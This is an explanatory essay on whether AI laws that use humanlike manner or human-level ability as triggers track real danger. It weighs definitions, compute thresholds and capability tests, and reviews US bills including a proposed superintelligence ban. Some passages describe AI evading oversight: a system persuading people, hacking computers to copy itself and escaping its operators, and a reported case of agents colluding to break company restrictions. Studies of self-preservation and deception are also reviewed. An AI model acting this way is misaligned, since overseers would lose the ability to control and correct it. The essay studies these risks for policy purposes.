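# Does regulating AI by how humanlike it seems track how dangerous it is?

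## What "humanlike" means and how a rule decides which AI systems it covers

Any law on artificial intelligence must define which systems it covers. Some rules apply to systems that talk like people or match people at a range of tasks. Others apply to systems that took a lot of computing power to train, systems that show a dangerous ability in a test, or any software that an employer or a bank uses for a certain kind of decision. These criteria cover different systems, and the systems that most resemble people aren't necessarily the ones that can do the most harm.

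One common kind of chatbot has a name and a warm voice. It asks about the user's day, remembers the answer and reminds them of friends' birthdays, but it can do little else. Evo 2, by contrast, was trained on 9 trillion base pairs of DNA, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, 2026). It takes in DNA letters and outputs more of them, and it can't hold a conversation. Given a snippet of a virus that infects bacteria, it generated whole new genomes for that virus. Researchers synthesised nearly 300 of them and ended up with 16 that were exceptionally good at killing the bacterium E. coli, according to Stanford University's *AI designs a novel E. coli killer* (2026). Anyone can download the model for free.

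Whether human resemblance is a good guide to danger depends on the kind of resemblance and the kind of danger. A lawmaker worried about engineered viruses would want to monitor Evo 2 and could ignore the chatbot, while one worried about lonely people growing attached to software would rightly do the reverse.

### Manner, ability and process

People use "humanlike" for at least three properties. Humanlike manner means resembling a person on the surface, through things like a natural voice, a persona, expressed emotion or small talk. Human-level ability means performing as well as or better than people on one task or many, whatever the system sounds like. Humanlike process means reaching answers through something resembling human thought.

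A system can rate high on one of these and low on another. A chess program plays better than any person, but it has no humanlike manner and examines far more positions than a human player could. The birthday chatbot has a humanlike manner but little ability. Evo 2 is hard to compare with people because its task has no natural human baseline. Brian Hie, the Stanford engineer who created it, says it is extraordinarily hard for a person to look at a string of 5,400 DNA letters and make sense of it gene by gene. The model is well beyond human level on that task but can't do nearly anything else that people do.

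Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* sorts definitions of AI by whether they concern how a system thinks or how it behaves, and by whether they compare the system with people or with an ideal of rationality. A rational system, roughly, does the best thing given its goal and what it knows. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2020) matches each of the four combinations with a definition from a real organisation.

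| Standard | Behaviour | Thought |
|---|---|---|
| Human | The system performs as well as people, or acts as they do. Example: the Alan Turing Institute's "things that require intelligence when done by humans" | The system processes information in ways that human cognition inspired. Example: Deutsche Telekom's "imitation of human intelligence processes by machines" |
| Ideal | The system achieves its specified goals as well as possible. Example: the European Commission's systems that analyse their environment and act "to achieve specific goals" | The system reasons by idealised rules of inference. Example: Google's "computer programming that learns and adapts" |

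The top left cell is a problem for regulation because it covers both manner and ability. The Turing test, the best-known standard of that type, combines them too. In Alan Turing's 1950 proposal, a machine passes if an interrogator who exchanges written messages with it cannot tell it from a person, so it needs a human conversational style and enough competence to answer the questions. The difference mattered little while no machine had much of either. Now a cheap model can have the style without the competence, and a legal text about systems that "act like a human" doesn't specify which of the two it means. Evo 2 fits most naturally in the bottom left cell, where nobody compares it with a person.

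Process is the worst basis for a rule, because officials would have to look inside the system. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. They describe neural networks, the technology beneath nearly all current AI, as only loosely inspired by the brain. Some legislators have still used process to define AI. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, the legal scholar Jonas Schuett (2019) quotes a US defence statute whose definition of AI includes systems "designed to think or act like a human, including cognitive architectures and neural networks". Read literally, this definition would cover Evo 2, because it is a neural network.

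Policy documents have tended to define AI by comparing it with humans. Krafft and colleagues reviewed 40 documents published by governments, companies and non-governmental organisations between 2017 and 2019. Of the definitions they found, 57% compared AI with human thought or behaviour. Fifteen of the documents made recommendations about AI without defining it. AI researchers preferred the ideal standard. It appeared in 72% of the definitions they wrote themselves, though only 18 people wrote one. In a separate survey of 86 researchers, 65% chose an ideal-standard example as the best definition. Krafft and colleagues feared that talk of humanlike machines would draw attention to hypothetical future systems and away from those already in use, such as the cameras police use to read licence plates. Leading systems now pass professional licensing exams in law and medicine, as Bengio and colleagues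 note, so a rule about human-level ability would no longer apply only to hypothetical systems. But licence plate readers are still not humanlike, so the concern about overlooking them remains.

### Hazard, risk and the harms at issue

Safety engineers distinguish hazard from risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) uses their definitions, in which a hazard is a potential source of harm and risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. An AI system's hazard is what it could do that would cause harm. Its risk also depends on how people use it, what safeguards surround it and how many people it reaches. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) gives the example of a language model whose answers disadvantage some groups. The biased answers are the hazard. To determine the risk, an assessor has to ask how severe the resulting harm could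 be, up to incitement or discrimination that injures several people, and how likely that harm is.

Evo 2's hazard depends heavily on its training data. Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the branch of life that includes humans, and their tests found the model's output "effectively random" for the proteins of disease-causing viruses, according to *Evo 2*, a progress note from Arc Institute, which led the project. The hazard also depends on what happens after release. Hie accepts that bad actors could use modified versions, but argues that existing pathogens are the greater risk because they are easier to obtain and produce. That may well be true, but it doesn't show whether, or by how much, releasing the model adds to the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose, which Bengio and colleagues call marginal risk.

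The birthday chatbot has the opposite profile, a small hazard with potentially enormous exposure. Companion apps, which offer users an emotional relationship with a chatbot, have tens of millions of users. If an app with 20 million users seriously harmed one in a thousand, that would be 20,000 people. A test of the model alone would not reveal this. *AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark that sorts hazardous content in chatbots' answers into categories, warns that these categories were not designed to assess the risk of actual harm. Some content is hazardous only in context, such as sexual material, which may be an intended feature of some products.

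Disputes over AI rules mostly concern a handful of harms. Of these, emotional dependence and deception are the most closely related to a humanlike manner. The Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* relays evidence that some users are developing a "pathological" emotional dependence on AI. Deception means systematically causing false beliefs to achieve some goal, and it ranges from a chatbot that passes for a person to criminals' scams that use AI-generated content. Manner can also cause less obvious harm. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which language models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard tests stayed about the same.

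A system can produce unfair decisions without resembling a person. In 2020, after the pandemic stopped school exams, UK regulators used an algorithm to derive grades from teachers' assessments and historical data. It relied on decades-old statistical methods but had the same bias problems that people associate with complex AI, and senior civil servants resigned over it (O'Shaughnessy 2022, *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI*).

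Cyberattack and biological misuse depend on technical ability. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Loss of human control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Specialists have not settled where this hazard begins. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* leaves open whether a badly specified goal is a hazard in any system, or only in one that is also superintelligent and deliberately scheming.

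### Triggers and the ways they go wrong

A rule's trigger is the feature of a system that brings it under the rule. In practice, danger itself cannot be the trigger, because officials cannot observe it. The harm has usually not happened yet when the rule has to apply, tests before release do not reliably predict how a system will behave in use, and developers keep much of what they know about their models private. Lawmakers therefore use a proxy, a feature that officials can check and that tends to accompany danger. Speed limits work the same way, since police can measure a car's speed but not its chance of crashing.

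A proxy will catch some systems that pose little of the danger the rule is aimed at (false alarms) and fail to catch some dangerous ones (misses). Lawyers call definitions with these faults over-inclusive and under-inclusive, and Schuett stresses that a definition is over-inclusive only in relation to the regulation's objective. The birthday chatbot is a false alarm under a rule against biological weapons, but it may be what a rule against emotional dependence should catch.

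Schuett's examples show how definitions of AI can cover too much or too little. A definition that covers any system able to achieve goals includes game-playing programs, which need no regulation. It also excludes a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because the car fails to achieve its goal, even though that failure is what makes it dangerous. Any legal trigger based on impressive ability has this weakness. A law that applied only to systems that pass the Turing test would miss every self-driving car, because cars do not converse. It would also be unworkable, since a court could hardly run the test each time it had to decide whether the law applied.

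Accuracy competes with other demands on a legal definition, including workability. Schuett wants a definition to be precise, understandable to non-experts, practicable with the information people have, and flexible enough to survive technical change. O'Shaughnessy points out that definitions comparing AI with humans adapt easily as the technology advances, while technical definitions are legally precise but quickly become outdated. An influential definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development covered systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions", so it arguably left out systems that generate text and pictures. Broad definitions can also cause problems. A New York City task force, set up in 2017 to examine the city's automated decision systems, stalled when an agency objected that the proposed definition might include spreadsheet formulas. After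 eighteen months, its work had shrunk to defining which systems should be subject to oversight.

### The main families of trigger

Most AI rules use one or more of five kinds of trigger to decide which systems they cover. Manner triggers apply to systems that present themselves as a person would, such as companion chatbots. Ability triggers apply to systems that match or exceed people, on one task or across many. Compute thresholds apply to models whose training took more than a set number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers (FLOP), commonly 10^25 or 10^26. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help someone do, a specified harmful thing, and a rule can apply to the models that can. Deployment-context triggers depend on where people use a system, who uses it and on whom, and what power it has to act.

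Context can distinguish systems that are otherwise alike. Schuett imagines two virtual assistants, one that reminds its user of friends' birthdays and another that can buy things. They might share a voice and even an underlying model, but only the second can spend the user's money. A rule based on capability alone can also group systems that pose very different risks. An industrial robot and a vending machine both move physical objects, but they differ greatly in their potential to injure people. Schuett proposes combining elements, as in a rule for facial recognition systems that police use and that rely on a particular training method. A rule that requires several features at once covers fewer harmless systems but misses more dangerous ones, while a rule that accepts any one of them does the opposite.

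A trigger tracks danger if the systems it catches are much more likely to be dangerous, in the way the rule is meant to prevent, than the systems it leaves out. Suppose 10 systems in 1,000 are dangerous. A narrow trigger catches 100 systems, 8 of them dangerous. That is 8% of the systems it catches, compared with about 0.2% (2 in 900) of the rest, a ratio of 36 to 1. A broad trigger catches 600 systems, 7 of them dangerous. That is about 1.2%, compared with 0.75% (3 in 400) of the rest, a ratio of less than 2 to 1. The broad trigger catches most of the dangerous systems mainly because it catches most systems, and picking 600 at random would catch 6 of the dangerous ones on average.

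Even the narrow trigger wrongly flags 92 systems while correctly flagging 8. That may be tolerable if the rule only requires developers to label a product, but not if it requires them to apply for a licence. The count also gives every dangerous system equal weight. If the 2 dangerous systems the trigger misses could each kill thousands of people, while the 8 it flags could at worst injure a few, a ratio of 36 to 1 would badly overstate how well the trigger works.

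## The arguments for and against treating human resemblance as a sign of danger

A feature can be a good trigger for regulation because it causes harm, as speed does in a car crash, or because dangerous systems tend to have it. The arguments for using human resemblance are of both kinds. A humanlike manner may directly deceive people or make them attached to software. Broad human-level ability is supposed to indicate that a system could replace people or outmanoeuvre those meant to control it.

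### Systems that match people across many tasks

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) makes the most developed case for a human-level trigger. Aguirre wants governments to stop companies from building AI that combines autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (handling a wide range of tasks, including new ones) and intelligence (competence at those tasks). Many systems have only one of these properties. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins as well as experts do but does nothing else. A self-driving car acts on its own but can only drive. People have all three properties, and Aguirre argues that this combination makes people highly effective and would let machines that had it replace them wholesale.

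The argument for treating human resemblance as a sign of danger is strongest for loss of control. A system trying to escape its operators would probably need several skills at once. It might have to persuade people to help it, break into computers to copy itself, get money and follow a long plan unnoticed. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a system with superhuman skill in one field, such as chess or finding cancer in medical images, is unlikely to have the general knowledge this takes. A generalist may have it, because training on many fields lets a model reason by analogy from one to another and sometimes gives it skills nobody trained it for.

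People could also lose control without any system scheming to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have stayed in line with human interests only because they needed people to take part. If machines outcompete people in almost every role, from labour to decision-making to companionship, the paper argues, that need will disappear and human influence will go with it. Employers replace a worker when a machine outcompetes that worker, so comparison with humans seems a natural measure of this risk. But they do this one job at a time, so a thousand narrow systems could together have the same effect without any of them matching a person broadly.

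These arguments have little bearing on misuse, because a person willing to do harm can use a narrow model that never escapes anyone's control. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also fear superintelligence, but they stress that AI abilities are uneven, so a system can be expert at one thing and poor at another. They would rather base policy on particular high-stakes abilities, such as hacking, virology and AI research, than on a general threshold of human-level ability.

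A test of broad human-level ability can miss a system that is dangerous in one domain. Suppose testers score systems in ten domains, with human level set at 1. System A scores 1 in all ten. System B scores 0.1 in nine domains and 5 in the tenth, which is virus design. The test would flag A but not B, even though B scores five times as high in the dangerous domain. If the test used the average, B would score (9 × 0.1 + 5) / 10 = 0.59, and would reach 1 only when its virus-design score rose to 9.1. If the test counted the domains at human level, it would never flag B, however good B became at designing viruses. A version of Evo 2 whose developers had left human viruses in the training data might look a lot like B.

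The example also depends on which humans define a score of 1. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean a system at roughly the median human's level on most cognitive tasks. The median human cannot design a virus, so a score of 1 on that scale would not be alarming. If 1 means the level of a leading virologist, A is dangerous too. Aguirre admits that "human-level" is a problematic standard for this reason and uses top human capability instead. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) rates performance and generality separately, so it would at least identify B as a narrow system with very high performance.

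Aguirre's proposed tiers also cover narrow systems. A model that is strong only in intelligence would face no requirements during training but might need a safety case, a documented argument that it is safe enough, before deployment. His proposed liability rules are looser. Developers of highly general, capable and autonomous AI would be liable for any harm it did, whether or not they were at fault, while developers of "narrow" AI could claim an exemption and face only ordinary liability. An agency or accredited auditor would have to approve the claim. If the reviewer checked only whether the system was narrow, B would qualify for the exemption.

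It is also unclear how capable a system has to be before it could escape control. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight relevant properties, including strategic deception, self-preservation and self-replication. They rated each study on whether it measured the property it set out to measure, whether it covered all of that property and whether its results would carry over to real use. They concluded that loss of control was "weakly plausible", a rating of the quality of the evidence rather than the probability of losing control. No study rated well on real-world relevance, and the two on self-replication had conflicting results. The systems studied date from mid-2025 or earlier and are well behind today's best. Uuk and colleagues don't think their result refutes the theoretical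 arguments about loss of control.

The 2026 safety report by Bengio and colleagues finds that abilities that could undermine human control have improved in tests, but that it is still difficult to say how capable a model must be before its risks justify mandatory precautions. No experiment has shown that the danger starts at human level, so a lawmaker who wrote "human level" into a statute would be choosing that threshold because it is familiar.

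### Manner as a cause of harm

The case for rules triggered by a humanlike manner is more direct, because the resemblance itself causes the harm. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (2026) makes a strong version of this case. It counts humanlike design as deception whenever the design extends to claims of humanlikeness, agency or selfhood, even if the designer didn't mean to mislead anyone. It calls such design a "dark pattern", a design that works against the user, because it exploits people's tendency to see minds in objects. The possible results include excessive trust and attachment to something that cannot feel empathy.

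*Situating Vulnerability* (2026) describes how developers tune chatbots to remember earlier conversations, address users warmly and maintain a continuity that feels like a relationship. Together these features invite users to treat the exchange as they would one with a person, even though no single feature deceives anyone. A chatbot might then endorse a false belief to stay agreeable, deepen a user's distress, displace the user's friends or fail to interrupt talk of self-harm.

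*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its chatbot's humanlike voice could promote emotional attachment among some users. It also describes a study by Hu and colleagues in which people who saw their AI companion as more humanlike and more personalised also felt more attached to it. This correlation doesn't show that seeing a chatbot as humanlike causes attachment, because people who are already attached to it may come to see it as more human. Separating the two explanations takes experiments that vary how humanlike the chatbot's manner is.

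Attachment to humanlike AI isn't always bad. Some users report social support, a chance to express themselves and short-term relief from loneliness. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* (2026) concludes that humanlike cues matter because they may foster false beliefs, misplaced trust, dependency or the disclosure of private information, and that they are not a problem in themselves. One author it covers, Marchegiani, doubts that humanlike design always counts as deception, because deception may require an intention to mislead.

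These replies narrow the case for regulating AI by its humanlike manner, but don't defeat it. A rule against emotional dependence based on manner alone would wrongly cover a satnav with a pleasant human voice, though hardly anyone confides in a satnav. A law would do better to combine manner with purpose or audience, for example by covering humanlike systems sold as companions or used by children. The argument also doesn't extend to other harms, since a warm voice doesn't make a chatbot better at hacking or virology.

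### A yardstick everyone understands

Comparisons with people are easy to understand, and Krafft and colleagues list accessibility to non-experts among their criteria for a policy definition. More than 71,000 people have signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A call to prohibit models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would probably have attracted fewer signatures.

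People can support a ban on superintelligence but disagree about which systems it would cover, because definitions set different thresholds relative to human performance. The campaign's statement defines superintelligence as outperforming all humans at "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while its press release, the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, says "most". A system that beat everyone at 60% of tasks would meet the press release's definition but not the statement's. *From AGI to ASI* sets an even higher threshold, requiring a system to outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks.

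A definition of AI based on human comparison also goes out of date more slowly than a list of techniques, which can be too broad even when it is new. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act defined AI partly through such a list. *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (2021) objected that AI overlaps with statistics and signal processing, and that nobody had ever tried to regulate signal processing so broadly, regardless of its use.

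In *You Might Be a Robot*, Casey and Lemley (2019) draw a similar lesson from older technology law. One of their examples, relayed by Insurance Journal (2019), is a 1980s American cybersecurity statute covering "federal interest computers". Its drafters didn't foresee how widespread computers would become, and it now technically applies to a surprising number of refrigerators. Casey and Lemley want courts to identify robots case by case from how they function, an approach they call Turing's Razor. If definitions are necessary, they want regulators to write them and replace them often. Deciding case by case keeps the law flexible, but a company may not find out whether the law covers its product until it is in court.

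### Schuett's case against definitions of AI

Schuett thinks lawmakers should not use the term AI to set a law's scope at all. The argument starts from six requirements for a legal definition, most of which come from European and American legal principles. In the EU, the principle of proportionality stops a law from going further than its objective requires, so a definition shouldn't cover harmless systems. A law should also be effective, so the definition shouldn't leave out dangerous systems. The definition has to be precise and understandable because people must be able to work out what the law demands of them, and US courts can strike down a law that is too vague for that. Good legislative practice adds that the definition should be practicable, to spare courts unnecessary work, and flexible, so that legislators don't have to update it constantly.

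Definitions that refer to human intelligence are imprecise. Scholars disagree about what human intelligence is, so a law that relies on the concept leaves judges to settle the question. Replacing "intelligent" with "rational" helps little. No system always picks the best action, so a court would have to decide how often a system must do so to count as rational. The Turing test supplies a procedure, but courts could not realistically use it. Popular culture also encourages people to picture AI as more humanlike than it is, which may mislead anyone who relies on the everyday meaning of "AI".

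Courts handle vague words all the time, but Schuett argues that vagueness is a matter of degree and that "AI" is close to the extreme. Judges would face the same problem if the term were left to them.

The alternative is to define a law's scope by the main causes of the risk it is meant to reduce. Schuett sorts these causes into techniques, applications and capabilities. Reinforcement learning, for example, is a technique that trains a system with rewards and can lead it to exploit loopholes in how its designers set them. Facial recognition is an application. Capabilities include moving physical objects, making decisions without human involvement and making decisions that affect someone's legal rights. The table gives Schuett's ratings of each approach against the six requirements.

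| Requirement | Definitions of "AI" | Techniques | Applications | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't cover too much | No | No | Yes | No |
| Doesn't cover too little | No | No | No | No |
| Precise | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understandable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Practicable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flexible | Yes | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

### Where the alternative is weak

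In the top two rows, the ones about tracking danger, Schuett's alternatives get five noes and one yes. They improve on definitions of AI mainly by being clearer. A clear rule is useful, but courts could consistently apply it to the wrong systems.

Combining elements, as Schuett's rule for police facial recognition does, leaves a gap. The rule covers only systems that rely on supervised learning, which means training on labelled examples. A police force could avoid the rule by buying a system trained another way, even if that system misidentified the same people.

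Technique is the weakest element. Schuett suggests that a recruitment system using simple statistics would pose less risk than one using supervised learning. That may often be true, but the UK's 2020 school-grades algorithm had bias problems despite relying on decades-old statistical methods.

A general-purpose model's applications are hard to specify, because the same model might screen job applicants and look for software flaws. Schuett accepts that specific applications are less useful for regulating AGI, and doubts that anyone could define AGI precisely enough for a law. Schuett instead suggests targeting abilities that might lead to AGI, such as recursive self-improvement, defined as "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance". Read literally, this definition covers a chess program that gets better by playing against itself, yet Schuett criticises other definitions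 for including game-playing programs.

Capabilities seem precise in the table partly because the examples are binary, such as whether a robot can move objects. The ability to help someone make a weapon comes in degrees, and measuring it takes experts. A later paper, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), recommends compute as a first filter and thresholds of dangerous capability as the main trigger for safety measures. Ideally, regulators would limit risk itself. US aviation rules do this by requiring that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Koessler and colleagues think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable for that.

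### How accurate a trigger has to be

How accurate a trigger needs to be depends on what the rule requires of the systems it flags. In another invented example, 10 of 100 systems are dangerous, and a trigger flags 30 systems, 6 of them dangerous.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 66 | 70 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The trigger flags 60% of the dangerous systems. Only 20% of the systems it flags are dangerous, though that is still twice the base rate of 10%. The correlation between a flag and danger is (6 × 66 − 24 × 4) / √(30 × 70 × 10 × 90), or about 0.22. On this scale, 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match, so a flag is only weak evidence of danger.

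Suppose the rule requires each of the 30 flagged systems to disclose that it is software, at a cost of £1,000 per system. The total cost is £30,000, so the rule is worthwhile if it prevents more than £5,000 of harm for each of the 6 dangerous systems it flags. Now suppose the rule bans the flagged systems instead, and each is worth £10 million to its developer and users. The ban costs £300 million, so it has to prevent more than £50 million of harm for each dangerous system it flags. It also takes 24 harmless products off the market and leaves 4 dangerous ones on sale.

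*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) concludes that lawmakers should attach light, provisional duties to crude proxies and keep burdensome, definitive ones for better proxies. One light duty is closer examination. If all 30 flagged systems had to take an accurate test of dangerous capabilities, testers would find 6 dangerous systems with 30 tests instead of 100, and they would clear the 24 harmless ones. But nobody would test the 4 dangerous systems that the trigger missed. A first filter therefore has to catch nearly all the dangerous systems, even if it raises many false alarms, and this one catches only 60%.

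Supporters of a ban can reply that these sums look petty if the harm is a pandemic or human extinction. Bengio and colleagues' paper on superintelligent agents invokes the precautionary principle for extremely severe harms of unknown likelihood. With stakes like that, a ban could be justified even if only a fifth of its targets were dangerous. But the same stakes make the 4 missed systems much worse, which is a reason to be strict and to spend heavily on finding a better trigger than human resemblance.

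### Avoidance

A legal test for which AI systems to regulate can become less accurate once it is law, because developers change their products to avoid meeting it. A humanlike manner is unusually easy to change. A chatbot's name, voice and friendly tone often come from a voice setting and some written instructions from the developer. Developers can rewrite those instructions in minutes to ask for terse, impersonal answers, and the model can still answer the same questions about chemistry or software flaws. Users can often restore the persona by asking for it.

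A developer who drops the persona to escape a rule against emotional dependence has done roughly what the rule was for. If the rule is meant to prevent cyberattacks, however, dropping the persona lets the developer escape it without making the system any safer. If the developers of 3 of the 6 dangerous systems in the screening example dropped the persona, the trigger would flag 27 systems, of which only 3 (11%) would be dangerous, barely better than choosing at random.

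Physical resemblance has the same weakness. In November 2025, two US senators introduced the Humanoid ROBOT Act to reduce national security risks from humanoid robots made in certain countries. The bill defines a humanoid by its head, torso, arms and legs, or by a shape that "resembles a human silhouette". The Foundation for American Innovation's *Nobody Knows What a Robot Is* (2026) points out that robots with two arms and wheels can leak data or let in remote attackers just as easily, and that courts would have to decide whether they look human enough to be covered. Another robotics bill, the GUARD Act of 2026, covers robots that move on two or four limbs, which leaves out wheeled and six-legged robots. A manufacturer could avoid that bill by replacing a robot's legs with wheels and keeping the same software.

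Developers can avoid other triggers too, although they usually have to give up more to do so. *Training Compute Thresholds* notes that a developer who cuts training compute generally ends up with a less capable model. Lowering a model's score on a particular benchmark, however, might not make it much less capable. A company could also avoid a test of breadth by splitting a generalist like System A into ten specialists and letting customers combine them.

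Careful drafting can close some of these gaps. Aguirre's definition of strong autonomy includes systems that someone could easily make autonomous, so a developer couldn't avoid it by removing a few features. Similar wording wouldn't work for a rule triggered by a humanlike manner. Almost any language model can talk like a friend if a developer tells it to, so the rule would cover nearly all of them.

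## Laws and bills that compare AI with human abilities

One of the first federal definitions of AI in the United States relied partly on a comparison with people. Section 238(g) of the defence act for 2019, which became law in August 2018, counts a system as AI if it fits any of five descriptions. Two of these mention humans, covering systems that solve tasks "requiring human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication ..." and systems "designed to think or act like a human". The other three cover systems that learn from data or handle unpredictable circumstances without much oversight, techniques that approximate a cognitive task, and systems designed to act rationally.

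A system counts as AI if it fits any one of the descriptions, so the human comparisons add very little. Evo 2 and any licence plate reader built with machine learning qualify because they learned from data. Almost the only systems that need the comparisons to qualify are ones like ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's sentences into questions. Its creator designed it to act like a human, but it followed a simple script and learned nothing.

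Congress dropped both comparisons in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which defines AI as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". The wording comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). This definition still covers Evo 2, which predicts DNA letters, but probably not ELIZA. So it covers much the same systems as the old one, but officials can apply it without deciding what counts as humanlike.

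Neither act restricted what developers could build. The 2018 provision organised the Pentagon's work on AI and the 2020 act coordinated federal research, so covering a harmless program had almost no consequences. Congress left the older definition in force, and in 2024 the White House budget office was still using it in its rules for federal agencies. The definition matters more there because the rules required agencies to take extra precautions with some of the systems it covered.

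### How researchers and policy documents defined AI

Early in 2020, Krafft and colleagues recommended the OECD wording as a definition for policymakers. Their argument began with an earlier study in Seattle, where members of the team found that city employees did not regard licence plate readers or software that compares faces with police booking photographs as AI. For the 2020 paper, they showed 98 AI researchers pictures and descriptions of six technologies and asked whether each relied on AI.

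| Technology | Researchers who agreed that it relies on AI |
|---|---|
| Siri, Apple's voice assistant | 93% |
| Licence plate readers | 80% |
| Booking-photo comparison software | 74% |
| Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner | 60% |
| Infrared camera | 11% |
| Binoculars | 0% |

A city law on "AI" could therefore have left out two police tools that most specialists would have included. Siri, the only one of the six that talks, ranked first. Its humanlike manner may have helped, but recognising speech is also a standard AI task, and the survey can't separate the two explanations.

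The finding that researchers preferred to define AI by ideal function rests partly on 18 definitions that people in this survey wrote. Two coders sorted these into Russell and Norvig's four types and at first agreed on just 56% of them, which suggests that the types are hard to tell apart in practice. The second survey avoided this difficulty by asking 86 researchers to choose an example definition and the most important characteristic of AI. About two thirds preferred ideal function in each case. The team repeated the first survey with 108 people and the second with 44, recruited through social media and the team's own contacts, and found the same pattern.

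Most definitions in the policy documents, by contrast, compared AI with people. As a cross-check, Krafft and colleagues counted how many definitions contained the word "human", and found it in 62% of those in the documents and 28% of those by researchers. This check is weak. The researchers' figure is five out of only 18 definitions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 51%. The word is also a poor sign of a comparison. The OECD definition that the team recommends would have counted because it refers to "human-defined objectives", although it doesn't compare AI with people.

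The documents' percentages also come from a small sample, because only 25 documents defined AI. Still, the second survey makes it fairly safe to say that researchers in 2019 preferred to define AI by function. It is less clear that the documents represent lawmakers, because they included guidelines from companies and campaign groups. The team used documents because policymakers were harder to survey.

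### Whether human comparisons only describe future systems

Definitions of AI that compare software with people one task at a time already covered ordinary products in 2019. A committee of the UK House of Commons defines AI as software that simulates "elements of human behaviour such as learning, reasoning and classification", which includes a number plate reader because it does classification. The Alan Turing Institute's definition, "things that require intelligence when done by humans", also covers the reader, since a person needs some intelligence to read a number plate. Krafft and colleagues, who cite the committee's definition, concluded that definitions based on human capabilities mostly fit hypothetical future technology. That criticism applies only to definitions that require a system to match people across many tasks at once.

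By 2026 that kind of breadth was much less hypothetical. Leading models can pass professional exams and work together without supervision. In July 2026 the public learned that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI had gotten onto the internet on their own, sent each other tens of thousands of messages and coordinated to break the company's restrictions, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders's office in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. A survey of researchers today might well give different results from the first survey by Krafft and colleagues in 2019, in which 42% agreed that existential threats were relevant to AI research, compared with 82% for economic inequality and 83% for oppression and discrimination.

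The underlying worry, that focusing on humanlike AI leaves existing tools without scrutiny, has held up better. Congress's recent bills on superintelligence focus on the most advanced models, and none of their tests would cover a licence plate reader that keeps misidentifying cars.

### The ban on superintelligence

Those bills use the comparison with humans to decide what nobody may build, which the 2018 definition did not do. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S.5493 in the Senate) on 23 September 2026. The bill has not become law, and it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune, *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

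Under the Sanders bill, a system counts as superintelligent if it outperforms people cognitively in most domains or tasks, or if it is capable of planning and bringing about humanity's destruction or disempowerment (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Companies would also have to stop work on models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. After the pause, they would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

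*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary that Sanders and Casar released with their announcement on 3 September, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". But press accounts of the introduced bill all use "exceeds" or an equivalent. The difference matters because many writers define AGI as AI that matches people. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes AGI as AI that could equal human reasoning and superintelligence as AI that surpasses it. Under the summary's wording, then, the ban would begin at AGI.

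"A broad range" is also easier to satisfy than "most". Suppose a model performs as well as people on 40% of tasks and worse on the rest. The summary's definition might well cover it, but the definition in the introduced bill would not, because the model doesn't outperform people on any task. The sponsors may never have intended a difference. Their press release of 3 September refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence", although the summary released with it says "match or exceed".

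The disempowerment test is based directly on the hazard rather than on a comparison with people. That is an advantage in principle, but officials can't observe whether a system is able to overthrow humanity until it tries, so they would have to infer this from narrower tests. The test is also limited because the system itself must be able to plan and carry out the takeover. If a terrorist uses a specialised model to design a virus, the terrorist does the planning, so the model might not qualify. The test also wouldn't cover a gradual loss of human influence through competition in the job market, since that could happen without any system planning it.

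### The "precursor" traits

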